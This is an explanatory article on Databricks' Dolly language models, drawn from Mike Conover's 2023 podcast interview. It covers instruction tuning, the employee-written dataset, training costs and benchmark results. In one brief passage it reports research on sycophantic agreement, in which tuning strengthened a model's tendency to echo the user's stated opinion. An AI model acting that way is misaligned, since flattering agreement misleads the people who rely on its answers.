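# Mike Conover on Dolly and Open Language Models: The 2023 Latent Space Interview

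## The interview and the first Dolly model

Databricks, a company that sells software for storing and analysing data, released the Dolly family of language models in March and April 2023. The models answer written requests, as ChatGPT does, and anyone could download them. Mike Conover, the engineer who led the team that built them, explained the process in *Mapping the future of truly Open Models and Training Dolly for $30*, an episode of Latent Space, a podcast for engineers who work with AI. The hosts were Alessio Fanelli, a partner at the venture capital firm Decibel, and Shawn Wang, known as swyx, the editor of Latent Space. They recorded the conversation in a San Francisco studio in mid-April 2023, days after the second Dolly model appeared, and published it later that month.

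Conover came to language models from the study of networks. His doctorate at Indiana University was on propaganda and misinformation on Twitter. He then worked on LinkedIn's news feed and on SkipFlag, a start-up that built knowledge graphs for businesses, and became a director of machine learning at Workday after it bought SkipFlag. Silicon Flatirons' *Mike Conover*, a short biography, credits him with setting up and leading Databricks' work on open language models. By the time he returned to Latent Space in 2024 for the episode *How AI is Eating Finance*, he had left Databricks to found Brightwave, which makes a research assistant for investors. Fanelli's firm was among its first backers.

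### Base models and instruction tuning

A language model is a program that predicts text. Given a run of words, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks a token, adds it to the run and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers. The number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size. In pretraining, developers feed the model a vast body of text, and an algorithm gradually adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually came next more probable. This first stage of training is long and costly, and it produces a base model.

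A base model has learned a good deal of grammar and many facts, but it only continues text. Conover told the hosts that the base model used for the first Dolly would complete a prompt as though the prompt came from a random web page. It might follow a question with an answer or with nine more questions, since web pages contain both.

Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller dataset in order to change how the model behaves. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on pairs of requests and good responses. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, give a formula for the quantity that this training makes as small as possible. In slightly simpler notation it is:

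$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i \in R} \log p_\theta(w_i \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1})$$

Here θ is the model's parameters, the *w*'s are the tokens of an example in order, and *R* is the set of positions of the response tokens. Each response token adds more to the sum the lower the probability the model assigned it. The sum excludes the request's tokens, so training rewards the model only for producing answers. Otherwise, the objective is the same as in pretraining, applied to different text.

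### LLaMA and Alpaca

In early 2023, the strongest instruction-following models belonged to companies that sold access but did not release the parameters. Meta offered somewhat more open access on 24 February, when *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) announced base models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, trained on 1 to 1.4 trillion tokens. The licence allowed only noncommercial research, and Meta approved applicants case by case.

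LLaMA was not trained to follow instructions. Seventeen days after its release, a Stanford group trained it to do so for less than $600, including the cost of generating the data. For *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) started with 175 requests and responses written by people. They showed samples of these to text-davinci-003, a commercial OpenAI model, and had it generate 52,000 similar examples. They then fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA on these examples for three hours on eight graphics processors (GPUs). In a blind comparison with text-davinci-003, judged by five of the student authors, Alpaca won 90 times and lost 89. The group acknowledged that the test was limited in scale and variety. They also reported that Alpaca made things up more often than the OpenAI model, such as giving Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania.

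### Building Dolly 1.0

Databricks released Dolly 1.0 on 24 March, eleven days after Alpaca. It could move that fast because Conover's team already had code it could adapt. The team's regular job was forecasting and optimising the company's computing infrastructure, but it had used an internal hack day, around the time ChatGPT came out, to build a language-model feature for developers. Conover sent the feature to the chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, who told him to go ahead with it, and the team spent several months on such work.

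The team planned to repeat Alpaca's recipe on a different base model. When asked why he had not used LLaMA, Conover said that Databricks had requested the parameters and had not heard back. He also thought the project would be more interesting if anybody could build it. So the team used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that the research collective EleutherAI had released under a permissive licence in June 2021. Conover had worked with GPT-J before and knew that it wrote grammatical English. It was slightly smaller than the smallest LLaMA and had been trained on much less text. Databricks' *dolly-v1-6b Model Card* puts GPT-J's pretraining data, a public collection called the Pile, at 400 billion tokens, compared with a trillion or more for LLaMA.

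The team used Stanford's 52,000 instruction examples unchanged. A fixed template begins with a sentence that introduces the instruction, then puts the request and the response under separate headings and marks where the response ends. Without that marker, a base model may keep generating text after it has answered.

Training ran on a single rented machine with eight GPUs. The model was too large for one GPU, so the team used DeepSpeed, a free Microsoft library, to split it across all eight. One pass through the examples took 30 minutes, and Conover said it cost about $30. Databricks later published a version trained for ten passes.

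The announcement *Hello Dolly* (Conover, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) compares the outputs of GPT-J and Dolly. In one prompt, the writer is selling a Nikon D-750 camera and asks for a short blurb for the advertisement. GPT-J's continuation reads like the comments under a classified listing. Someone is unsure whether the site allows a location, someone has owned the camera for a week, and someone else asks "please let me know that this is a scam". This is quite a good prediction of what might follow the prompt on a web page. Dolly writes an advertisement that asks whether the reader wants a reliable camera, praises the sensor, video resolution, grip and Wi-Fi, and ends by urging the reader to buy.

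Dolly's text contains factual errors. It credits the D750 camera with nine-point autofocus, but the camera has 51 points. Another prompt in the announcement asks for five science fiction books, and Dolly lists *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* twice and includes *The Lord of the Rings*, which is fantasy. Conover and colleagues were open about these flaws and told readers to focus on the change in the model's behaviour rather than the quality of its text. On the day of release, the software developer Simon Willison (2023) wrote in *Hello Dolly* that tuning had turned a model "extremely difficult to interact with" into something much closer to ChatGPT. He regretted the choice of Stanford's data, whose terms restricted Dolly to research.

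### Instruction data or model size?

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 175 billion parameters, and Dolly did recognisably similar things with 6 billion and an old design. Conover and his colleagues at Databricks therefore suggested that much of what made ChatGPT seem so much better than earlier models might come from focused instruction data rather than from larger or better base models.

The announcement does not provide enough evidence for that claim. The company chose the examples and compared only one base model before and after training on one dataset. The comparison shows that the data had an effect, but not how much a better base model would have added. Separating the two effects would require training several base models on the same dataset and the same base model on several datasets.

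Databricks' own measurements already supported a narrower reading. The model card lists scores on seven standard tests of general knowledge, reading and common sense. After one pass through the Alpaca data, Dolly scored above GPT-J on four and below it on three, with every gap under five percentage points. Conover raised this himself in the interview, saying that the scores were almost identical but the character of the two models was completely different, and concluded that the field needed better tests. He had a point, since none of the seven tests measures how well a model follows instructions. But they do measure some of a model's knowledge and reasoning, and the tuning had changed those results very little.

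Two months after Dolly's release, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) examined the same method on a larger scale in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens, mostly conversations with ChatGPT that users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70 percent of the best model's outputs as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on a test of factual recall that used questions people had typed into Google, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA answered 20 percent correctly before tuning and 15 percent after, while ChatGPT answered 31 percent correctly. Tuning had improved the model's style, and the raters had apparently mistaken its authoritative tone for knowledge. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untuned LLaMA did so 13 percent of the time and the tuned model 81 percent. GPT-4 rated 57 percent of outputs as authoritative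 in tone before tuning and 98 percent after.

However, fine-tuning on 6,000 questions and answers like those in the test raised the 13-billion-parameter model to 27 percent, so a small dataset can help a good deal with one narrow task. For broad improvement, using a larger base model helped more than adding data, and the researchers urged open developers to work on base models.

Wang and colleagues ran the controlled comparison that Databricks had lacked. They trained four base models of about 7 billion parameters on the same mixture of instruction data and scored each on six tests. In the open-ended test, GPT-4 chose between each model's answers and those of text-davinci-003.

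| Base model | Pretraining tokens | Average of six tests | Preferred to text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 6.7B | 180 billion | 22.2 | 25.9% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 300 billion | 26.2 | 23.5% |
| LLaMA 7B | 1 trillion | 38.3 | 48.6% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 2 trillion | 45.7 | 57.3% |

The comparison doesn't include GPT-J, but it does include Pythia, a close relative that EleutherAI also developed and pretrained on the Pile. With identical tuning, Pythia performed much worse than both LLaMA models. All four models have nearly the same number of parameters, so size cannot explain the gap. The amount of pretraining text probably can, though the models also differ in other ways. Databricks was therefore wrong to play down the quality of the base model, even though it was right that a model need not be enormous.

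The companion experiment used LLaMA 13B as the base model throughout and varied the training data. The open-ended score ranged from 3.2 percent with one dataset to 70.5 percent with another, a wider range than changing the base model had produced. This is the best evidence for Databricks' side of the argument, but it deserves less weight because the score had a correlation of 0.96 with the number of different words in the models' answers. Training on Alpaca's data, which Dolly also used, raised LLaMA's score on a broad knowledge test from 42.3 to 45.0 and lowered its score on school mathematics from 14.5 to 9.5.

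Researchers now discuss this question as the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that later training mainly teaches it which style to answer in. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) traces the idea to LIMA, an experiment in which 1,000 carefully chosen examples were enough to turn a base model into a capable assistant. The paper also cites work in which tuning mostly changed the probabilities of connecting phrases, polite formulas and disclaimers, but its own results suggest that reasoning ability is less superficial.

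*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) replaces the vague words "knowledge" and "style" with a quantity, the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score on a task when it can call the model. The program may contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a small set of extra parameters. If a short program is enough, the model already contained most of what the task requires. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so the researchers searched for short programs and treated the lengths of the best ones as upper limits.

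Olmo 3, an open model of 7 billion parameters, could score at best 26.6 percent on a test of instruction following with random parameters and 68.5 percent after pretraining. Getting the most out of the pretrained model took a program of about 3 megabytes. After its developers' later training, making the program larger than about a kilobyte made little difference. Pretraining had made the performance possible, and the later training reduced the size of the program needed to get it. However, the later training had included practice data for the test. Still, the same explanation fits Dolly well. Half an hour of tuning could bring out the advertisement because GPT-J had already been trained on thousands of advertisements.

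Other recent results also suggest that ordinary instruction tuning adds little knowledge. *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* (2026) reports that more passes of fine-tuning barely helped models with gaps in medicine, law and finance, whereas further pretraining on text from those fields raised accuracy by 9 to 14 percent. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examined an 8-billion-parameter Llama before and after its later training. The components that retrieve answers had hardly changed, while those that carry the user's stated opinion had more than doubled in effect. Tuning can even lower performance. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) found that base models outscored their tuned versions on school mathematics when the prompt contained no worked examples, in one case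 by more than 32 points.

All of this concerns fine-tuning on small amounts of data, and developers now use more. In *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026) skipped pretraining and trained models from random parameters on about 100 billion tokens of worked solutions. The largest, with 14 billion parameters, solved 51 percent of a set of competitive programming problems, compared with 60 percent for a fully pretrained model with the same tuning. Since the models had no pretraining, the examples at that scale had built this ability rather than unlocked an existing one. The skill was narrow, however, and models trained only on programming did poorly at mathematics. Hassid and colleagues still regard pretraining as critical. One pass through Dolly's examples came to only about 5 million tokens, based on the average lengths that Wang and colleagues list,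 so Hassid and colleagues used about 20,000 times as many.

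## The employee-written dataset and Dolly 2.0

As soon as Databricks released Dolly 1.0, businesses asked whether they could use it commercially. Databricks answered "probably not!" in *Free Dolly* (2023), while Ali Ghodsi told SiliconANGLE (2023) that the answer was simply no. An OpenAI model had written the Alpaca examples, and OpenAI's terms of service forbid using its models' outputs to build a competitor. Koala, GPT4All and Vicuna, other open chat models of that spring, had the same problem.

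Companies still fight over this practice, known as distillation. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, and Chinese officials have reportedly defended it as a standard technique (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026).

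Databricks could avoid the restriction by replacing the examples. On the day Dolly 1.0 came out, Willison predicted that somebody would soon make a freely licensed substitute. Databricks did so 19 days later, on 12 April, when it released Dolly 2.0 with databricks-dolly-15k, a set of about 15,000 requests and responses that its own employees had written.

### Collecting the examples

In its introduction to the 2023 episode, Latent Space credits Conover's small team with convincing Ghodsi and 5,000 colleagues to contribute. Conover describes little persuasion. Ghodsi had already backed the team's earlier work, and he now led the recruiting, emailing thousands of employees twice a day to tell them to contribute. Conover said recruiting was easier than one would expect because people saw that something important was happening and wanted to be part of it.

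The team wanted the data quickly, so it collected the examples through Google Forms. It borrowed its task types from InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. Employees received a short description of each task and some typical prompts. In the dataset card, Databricks explains that it kept the guidelines short so that more people would finish. It warns users that this may have made the data less consistent.

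The company also turned the work into a contest with a leaderboard. In Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023), Ghodsi described incentives both for writing examples and for improving those of colleagues. He called the exercise "a reverse Jeopardy" that would show the model how to behave. The guidelines defined seven types of task:

| Task | What employees had to write | A record from the dataset |
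|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | A request for open-ended writing, with as many specific constraints as possible | Write a scene in which two actors discuss *Inception*. (One was confused but couldn't look away.) |
| Open question answering | A question that needs only general knowledge or a single search | Are lilies safe for cats? (No, they are toxic.) |
| Closed question answering | A question with a factual answer in an attached Wikipedia passage | When did the first Reading railway station open? (30 March 1840.) |
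| Information extraction | A request to pull particular items out of an attached Wikipedia passage | In which areas is Dar es Salaam Tanzania's most prominent city? (Arts, fashion, media, film, television, finance.) |
| Summarisation | A request to summarise a Wikipedia paragraph, taking no more than three to five minutes | Summarise the history of Key lime pie without quoting the text. (The answer gives the ingredients and the origin of the name.) |
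| Classification | A list of items to sort into categories | Which instrument is string and which is percussion, the cantaro or the gudok? (The gudok is string.) |
| Brainstorming | A request for many ideas | List six types of rain in Seattle. (Mist, drizzle, sleet, downpour, freezing rain, sun shower.) |

An eighth, free-form category took anything else, such as whether dinosaurs had lips.

Employees chose the Wikipedia passages without guidance. Databricks told them not to use any other website, and explicitly told them not to use generative AI for either the requests or the responses. Text from ChatGPT would have brought back the legal problem the dataset was meant to avoid. The card doesn't describe any check on whether people followed these instructions. No rule could have kept ChatGPT from influencing the data indirectly. Conover thought that people had learned from it what to expect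 of an assistant, and that many of them wrote their answers in that style.

Halfway through, Databricks let employees answer questions their colleagues had posed. They had to choose questions they could reasonably expect to answer correctly and reword each one. This meant they didn't have to invent a new question each time, but it probably left some questions in the dataset in more than one wording.

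### How many people wrote it?

*Free Dolly* credits "more than 5,000 Databricks employees" with the dataset. Ghodsi told Tech Brew that the sample was close to 5,000 people in 40 countries. But Tech Brew also puts the whole workforce at 5,000, so nearly every employee would have had to take part. The dataset card refers only to "thousands" of employees, which is more plausible.

Even if all 5,000 contributed, they averaged only three records each, and people contribute unevenly to such projects. When a host asked about the leaderboard, Conover said that a few people always take it too far. The night before, he had been reading the paper on OpenAssistant, an instruction dataset written by volunteers on the internet. He recalled that about 12 people had produced 10 percent of the responses, though he was unsure of the number. He said Databricks' data had the same skew "to some degree", but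 less than an open call to the internet would have produced. Nobody outside the company can measure the skew, because the published records include the request, any reference passage, the response and the task type, but not the author. The 5,000 figure is therefore best read as the number of people Databricks asked.

### Summaries and short answers

Conover said summaries were especially hard to collect because they take a long time to write and require thought. He could list the people and places in a Wikipedia passage while watching television, but to summarise a text, the writer has to work out how its parts fit together. His hunch was that each summary probably gives a model more new information than a simpler record does, so the model should take longer to overfit, meaning to memorise its examples instead of learning the general skill. He said the company was still researching this.

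Summaries are also hard to judge. People take in an image at a glance, so a page of thumbnails is enough to show the results of an image search. Conover did not know what a thumbnail for language might look like, though he had been discussing the question with the head of AI at Notion, a maker of note-taking software. In practice, he read many samples from different models at successive points in training. He said later in the interview that a business that wants to know whether a summary is good needs a way to find out without asking a person.

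He was more definite about the length of responses. FLAN, a large earlier instruction dataset, covers more than a thousand tasks, but many of its responses are very brief. A typical task asks whether a sentence is positive or negative, and the response is one word. A model trained on short examples learns to assign a high probability to the end-of-response marker after only a few words. Conover's team had seen short examples produce models that gave short answers. He argued that developers who want a thoughtful explanation of how to build a campfire have to show the model one, and a Databricks employee had written four paragraphs on the subject.

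Wang and colleagues found that the average response was 31 tokens long in the version of FLAN they used, 65 in Alpaca and 91 in the Databricks data. Conover was still thinking about the end marker in 2024, when he told Latent Space that commercial models tended to stop at about 1,200 tokens however much material they had to summarise, so a summary of a whole book contained less detail than separate summaries of its chapters.

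### Building Dolly 2.0

For the new model, Databricks replaced GPT-J with Pythia-12B, which has twice as many parameters. Pythia is a family of base models that EleutherAI made for research. The largest has 12 billion parameters, and EleutherAI published copies of each model saved at intervals during training. Like any base model, Pythia will not respond as ChatGPT does, as EleutherAI warns in *Pythia-12B*.

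Conover admired Pythia for scientific reasons. Engineers design a jet turbine from a working model of aerodynamics, he said, but his team and Stanford's had found by trial that a little new data made an old model follow instructions. He wondered what else GPT-J could do that nobody had tried. With Pythia, researchers can compare models of different sizes at different stages of training and see when a behaviour appears. Conover hoped that a company wanting only summaries and question answering could eventually calculate how many examples to buy and how large a model to use, but he said that for now "we're just trying things and seeing if it works".

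He also thought that Pythia was probably undertrained. The largest model, Pythia-12B, was pretrained on 300 billion tokens, or 25 per parameter. This meets a newer guideline of 20 tokens per parameter, which one of the hosts mentioned. But that guideline is for getting the best model from a fixed computing budget, and a model can keep improving with far more text.

Databricks fine-tuned Pythia-12B and two smaller Pythia models, with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, on the employees' records alone. The dataset was small even by the standards of the time. Based on averages from Wang and colleagues, its responses total about 1.4 million tokens, compared with 3.4 million for Alpaca's. Some records were very long, however. The longest reference passage has about 23,500 characters, several times more than fits within Dolly's limit, which Latent Space gives as 1,024 tokens for a request and its answer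 combined.

Databricks released the model's parameters, the data and the training code, and allowed commercial use of all three. Databricks' *dolly-v2-12b Model Card* lists the model under the MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with it if they keep the copyright notice. The dataset's Creative Commons licence, CC BY-SA 3.0, requires anyone who publishes an altered version to credit the source and apply the same licence. Databricks probably chose it because Wikipedia's text came with the same condition.

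Databricks wrote in the model card that Dolly 2.0 was not state of the art and had trouble with complicated sentences, programming, mathematics, dates, lists of a given length and humour. The model also lacked some abilities of "the original model", such as writing well-formatted letters, and scored below Dolly 1.0 on some standard tests.

### Bias and errors in the records

Ghodsi told Tech Brew, "Whenever you have a sample, you have a sample bias." The contributors worked for a technology company, most were men, and there were "very few doctors, very few musicians" among them. He thought the data would still suit business uses and hoped other companies would add to it. According to the dataset card, some contributors may also not be native English speakers.

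One record has both the bias and a mistake. The question is how to contribute to Spark, the open-source data-processing software on which Databricks built its business. The employee who answered began with "Yes" and wrote that anyone can contribute, but didn't explain how.

Other mistakes are easy to find near the top of the file. One response names William I as the king of Holland in 1806, but the king was Louis Bonaparte. Another calls a polygon one-dimensional. A response that should sort six pieces of sports equipment leaves out the shin guards, and one that should divide colours into primary and secondary gives an unsorted list of colours.

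A subtler and potentially more damaging fault is an answer that includes facts missing from its passage. The guidelines required the passage in an extraction task to contain everything needed for the answer. In a record about the boxer John Baldwin, however, the answer includes his birthplace and an Olympic bronze medal, neither of which is in the passage. These facts may well be right, but training on the example teaches a model to add information that its source does not contain, which is a problem for a business that wants answers drawn only from its own documents.

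Databricks corrected some of the faults after release, for instance by deleting records in which the response merely repeated the request. Users of Argilla, a tool for reviewing training data, also checked the records. Argilla's *Curate an instruction dataset for supervised fine-tuning* reports that an "important percentage" of the records they reviewed needed at least one change, most often to the response, but gives no figure. One user posted a complaint titled "Your employees were clearly bored" on Hugging Face, the site that hosts the dataset.

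### How the data did in outside tests

Wang and colleagues compared the Databricks records with other datasets on LLaMA 13B, which is a fair test of the records' quality. The open-ended score is again the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred to those of text-davinci-003.

| Dataset | Who wrote the responses | Records | Average response (tokens) | Average of six tests | Open-ended score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
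| FLAN V2 | Taken from existing research datasets | 100,000 | 31 | 29.8 | 3.2% |
| databricks-dolly-15k | Databricks employees | 15,011 | 91 | 30.5 | 13.7% |
| Alpaca | An OpenAI model | 52,002 | 65 | 29.0 | 21.9% |
| OpenAssistant | Volunteers | 34,795 | 213 | 36.9 | 58.1% |
| ShareGPT | Mostly ChatGPT, in conversations that users shared | 168,864 | 358 | 42.0 | 70.5% |

On average, LLaMA scored slightly higher when tuned on the employees' records than on Alpaca's, with fewer than a third as many examples. The employees' records produced better results than Alpaca's on factual knowledge, school mathematics, questions in other languages and programming, and improved on the untuned model in all four. The dataset therefore worked as a legal replacement for Alpaca. The exception among the fixed tests was a set of difficult reasoning tasks, where tuning on the Databricks data cut LLaMA's score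 from 39.3 to 28.4.

The Databricks data scored poorly on the open-ended evaluation. A likelier reason than human authorship is that GPT-4 tends to rate long, varied answers higher, and many of the Databricks responses are only a name or a single sentence. That fits what Conover had noticed about FLAN, but length cannot be the only factor, because Alpaca's responses are shorter on average and still scored higher. Human authorship cannot be the reason, since the OpenAssistant volunteers' data scored more than four times as high as the Databricks data.

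The data also did little to make a model safer. When the researchers prompted the untuned LLaMA to produce hateful text about various groups, 83 percent of its outputs were toxic. Tuning on the Databricks records lowered this to 79 percent, while Alpaca's data lowered it to 58 percent and OpenAssistant's to 5 percent. Ghodsi had told Tech Brew that such guardrails mattered less to businesses with narrow uses in mind. Andy Thurai, an analyst at Constellation Research, disagreed, and thought Dolly was a good first step for companies that already knew how to manage such models but "a very dangerous experiment" for beginners.

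### The dataset since 2023

Wang and colleagues included the records in the mixture of seven datasets they used to train their model, Tülu. The data works better as part of a mixture like this than as the only training data. In the dataset card, Databricks had also suggested using the employees' requests as samples from which a large open model would generate millions more. This would follow Alpaca's method without the restrictive terms.

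The dataset is still easy to get in 2026. Oumi, which makes open-source training software, includes a loader for the version that Argilla's users cleaned, and Google's TensorFlow catalogue includes the original. AIKosh, the Indian government's data portal, lists it too, as *Databricks Dolly 15k*, in an entry last updated in August 2026 with only three downloads. These listings are only weak evidence that many people use the dataset. Developers of general-purpose assistants now have little reason to use it, because they use much more data.

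When Conover returned to Latent Space in 2024, the hosts wrote in the show notes that no other company had repeated the exercise. Fanelli asked him why, since a bank like Goldman Sachs also has thousands of employees who could write examples. Conover first credited the courage of Databricks' leaders, whose attitude was "let's just ship it". He added that a company that makes such a dataset usually sees an advantage in being the only one to have it. Databricks, however, gained when more people had access to such data, presumably because it sells the software and computing that they use to train models.

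Fanelli said that many businesses he talked to were spending heavily on Scale AI, which supplies human-written training data, and were baffled when he suggested they do the work themselves. Conover thought the hard part was organising people. Earlier he had said that Google's instructions for the people who rate its search results run to around 100 pages, and that such rules are hard to apply consistently. Databricks had avoided the problem by using short guidelines in a one-off effort and accepting the resulting errors. He said a repeatable process is harder for a company to set up, and much of the work is "pretty unsexy, like people management work".

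## Training cost and the argument for small models

The $30 in the title of Conover's 2023 interview was the cost of one training run of the first Dolly. Databricks still used the figure for that model when it announced the second. Conover told Latent Space that he based the figure on the standard cloud price for a machine with eight A100s, Nvidia's AI chips. He thought the true cost was probably lower, since the run took less than an hour.

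In the Dolly 1.0 model card, Databricks names the machine, which Microsoft rents through its Azure cloud. Holori's *Azure standard nd96asr Price* (2026) and CloudOptimo's *Standard D4 v2 vs Standard ND96asr v4* both list it at $27.20 an hour, though Microsoft may have charged a different amount in 2023.

| Run | Training time | Cost at $27.20 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| One pass, according to the model card | 30 minutes | $13.60 |
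| Conover's estimate in the interview | Under an hour | Under $27.20 |
| Ghodsi's figure at the launch | Three hours | $81.60 |
| Ten passes, if each took 30 minutes | Five hours | $136 |

The three-hour figure came from Ghodsi himself, who spoke of "30 bucks, one server and three hours" in VentureBeat's *Databricks debuts ChatGPT-like Dolly, a clone any enterprise can own* (2023). He gave Reuters the same duration, according to ARY News' *Cheaper ChatGPT alternative introduced by Databricks*, and SiliconANGLE's *Databricks open-sources an AI it says is as good as ChatGPT* (2023) gives "less than three hours". But the announcement by Conover and colleagues now gives 30 minutes, so Databricks probably timed a faster run later or corrected a mistake.

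Three hours of training for $30 would have required a large discount. The model card is the most specific account because it gives the machine and the number of passes. By its figures, $30 would have more than covered a single pass. The version Databricks later published was trained for ten passes, which would have cost more than four times that amount.

Outsiders could reproduce Dolly 1.0 on modest equipment. Hugging Face's *Dolly Replication* describes a copy that took six hours to train on a workstation with two GPUs.

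### What the $30 leaves out

The largest omission is pretraining. Databricks started from GPT-J, which EleutherAI had already trained and released for free. In 2023 MosaicML, a start-up that helped companies train their own models, pretrained MPT-7B, a model of about the same size. This took 9.5 days on 440 GPUs and cost about $200,000, according to Latent Space's *MPT-7B and The Beginning of Context=Infinity*. That is about 100,000 GPU-hours, while one training pass for Dolly 1.0 took four GPU-hours. According to Conover and colleagues, each LLaMA model took more than 80,000 GPU-hours, which would cost at least $272,000 at the Azure machine's rate of $3.40 per GPU-hour.

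The $200,000 for MPT-7B covers only the final training run. Abhinav Venigalla, who led the work, told Latent Space that the model had taken six to 12 months to develop. Jonathan Frankle, MosaicML's chief scientist, joked about trying to use all the GPUs to test mixtures of training text. Conover's team also drew on months of earlier work for Dolly, and the $30 doesn't cover salaries or any failed runs.

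Employees also spent time writing the examples for Dolly 2.0. If each of the 15,000 examples took five minutes, they spent 1,250 hours in total. At an assumed $60 an hour, that comes to $75,000.

Once trained, a model has to fit in a chip's memory to run. The 12 billion parameters of Dolly 2.0, at two bytes each, take up 24 gigabytes, the entire memory of an A10, a cheaper Nvidia chip. In *Dolly*, the instructions that accompany the code, Databricks advises A10 users to load the model with one byte per parameter, which slightly changes its answers. The two smaller versions fit without this change.

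MosaicML chose a small model partly for this reason. Under the guideline of 20 tokens per parameter, a model of 7 billion parameters would be trained on 140 billion tokens, but MosaicML used a trillion. It accepted a less efficient training run to get a better model that people could still run at home.

The $30 figure is the cost of one more experiment once a base model, a dataset and working code exist. Conover found even that surprising. He said millions of examples and $10,000 would have sounded about right for changing a model's behaviour this much. Instead it took 50,000 examples and an afternoon, using free software for work that had required a PhD two years earlier.

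### The argument for small models

Databricks drew a wider conclusion from the low price. Two weeks after the launch, its chief technologist, Matei Zaharia, gave a podcast interview listed as PodRocket's *The Future is Small Models, with Matei Zaharia, CTO of Databricks* (2023).

In making his own case to Latent Space, Conover cited a prompt from the Dolly announcement that asks for a love letter to Edgar Allan Poe. He enjoyed Dolly's gothic reply but said that businesses have no use for such letters. A company that doesn't have to buy examples of them can spend the money on examples of the work it needs, such as summaries or answers drawn from its own documents. He thought of a model's parameters as a compressed store of language and facts, which suggests that a model built for fewer tasks could have fewer parameters. The best evidence from that year for such narrow training is the gain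 that Gudibande and colleagues got by training on 6,000 questions of a single type.

Conover also argued that many jobs don't require a model to write anything. A company that wants to know which customer support tickets are urgent can train a classifier, an older and cheaper program that chooses between fixed labels. Classifiers can also reduce a language model's workload. Conover said that generating one sample took 30 or 40 seconds without careful engineering, compared with 1.8 seconds on Databricks' system. A company that has tens of thousands of documents but only enough time to summarise some of them could use an older model to rank them first.

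Conover would use text generation only for tasks that other methods can't do. Given a support ticket, a language model can summarise the problem and, with a different prompt, draft a reply in the company's tone. He estimated that each task would once have taken a machine-learning team six to eight weeks, and he wasn't sure older methods could have produced the reply at all. He expected people to give up formulaic writing as gladly as accountants gave up calculating by hand when spreadsheets arrived.

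This example also weakens Conover's case. If a sales director can get both results by rewording a prompt, the weeks saved may be worth far more than the extra cost of running a large general model. Conover saw the problem and said it might make him look foolish in retrospect.

Andy Thurai, the analyst who considered Dolly dangerous for beginners, told Tech Brew that having 12 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion, would limit the model's versatility. He also said that a small model with little training data could give rude, short or toxic answers. Limited versatility doesn't weaken Conover's argument, because he held that a business can do without a versatile model. His team had also seen that short answers come at least partly from short training examples.

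Thurai's warning that an inexperienced company could end up paying more in the long run is harder to dismiss, because the $30 doesn't cover hiring someone who can tell whether the tuned model works.

### Why the benchmarks missed the difference

Standard tests were little help with that. The Dolly 2.0 model card gives scores on the same seven tests Databricks had used for Dolly 1.0. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for each base model and the Dolly model made from it. The last row is the geometric mean (the seventh root of the seven scores' product), which Databricks used to rank the models.

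| Test | GPT-J | Dolly 1.0, ten passes | Pythia-12B | Dolly 2.0, 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 38.2 | 41.0 | 36.4 | 40.8 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 62.2 | 63.0 | 62.7 | 63.9 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 36.3 | 38.5 | 34.6 | 38.8 |
| WinoGrande (working out whom or what a sentence refers to) | 65.1 | 64.3 | 63.6 | 61.6 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 66.3 | 67.7 | 66.8 | 70.8 |
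| PIQA (everyday physical sense) | 76.1 | 77.4 | 76.0 | 75.8 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 65.6 | 68.8 | 67.3 | 56.8 |
| Geometric mean | 56.6 | 58.3 | 56.0 | 56.8 |

Tuning raised the overall score by less than two points in both cases. The largest single change was on BoolQ, where Dolly 2.0 lost more than ten points even though the employees had written plenty of questions about passages. Databricks suspected the size and composition of its dataset but said the cause needed further study.

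Size seems to matter little in these scores. The 7-billion-parameter version of Dolly 2.0 scored 57.3 overall, slightly more than the 12-billion version, and the 6-billion-parameter Dolly 1.0 beat both. This is weak support for small models, however, because the highest score, 60.2, went to GPT-NeoX-20B, an EleutherAI base model with no instruction tuning.

Frankle explained the difficulty when he talked to Latent Space about MPT-7B. On a multiple-choice question, a tester can calculate the probability the model assigns to each answer and count the most probable one as its choice, so the model doesn't have to write a reply. GPT-J may therefore get a question right on a test but respond with forum chatter when a user asks the same thing. For summaries, researchers had formulas that measure how much of the wording matches a reference text, but Frankle considered them very poor because there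 are many good ways to summarise a paper. People are better judges, but they are too expensive to consult every ten minutes.

Conover suggested that a company collect judgments of summaries from its employees or paid workers and train a second model, known as a reward model, to predict them. The reward model would score most summaries, and people would review only those with the least certain scores. He told Latent Space that he was not yet an expert in this area and was "just trying to ship".

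### Comparing outputs and moving prompts

In the meantime, his team shared samples on Slack. They kept a set of 50 to 100 prompts, including the Poe letter and a request for advice on planning a backpacking trip. The engineers had seen many models answer these prompts, so they could quickly tell when a new dataset made the answers shorter, stranger or more likely to be lists.

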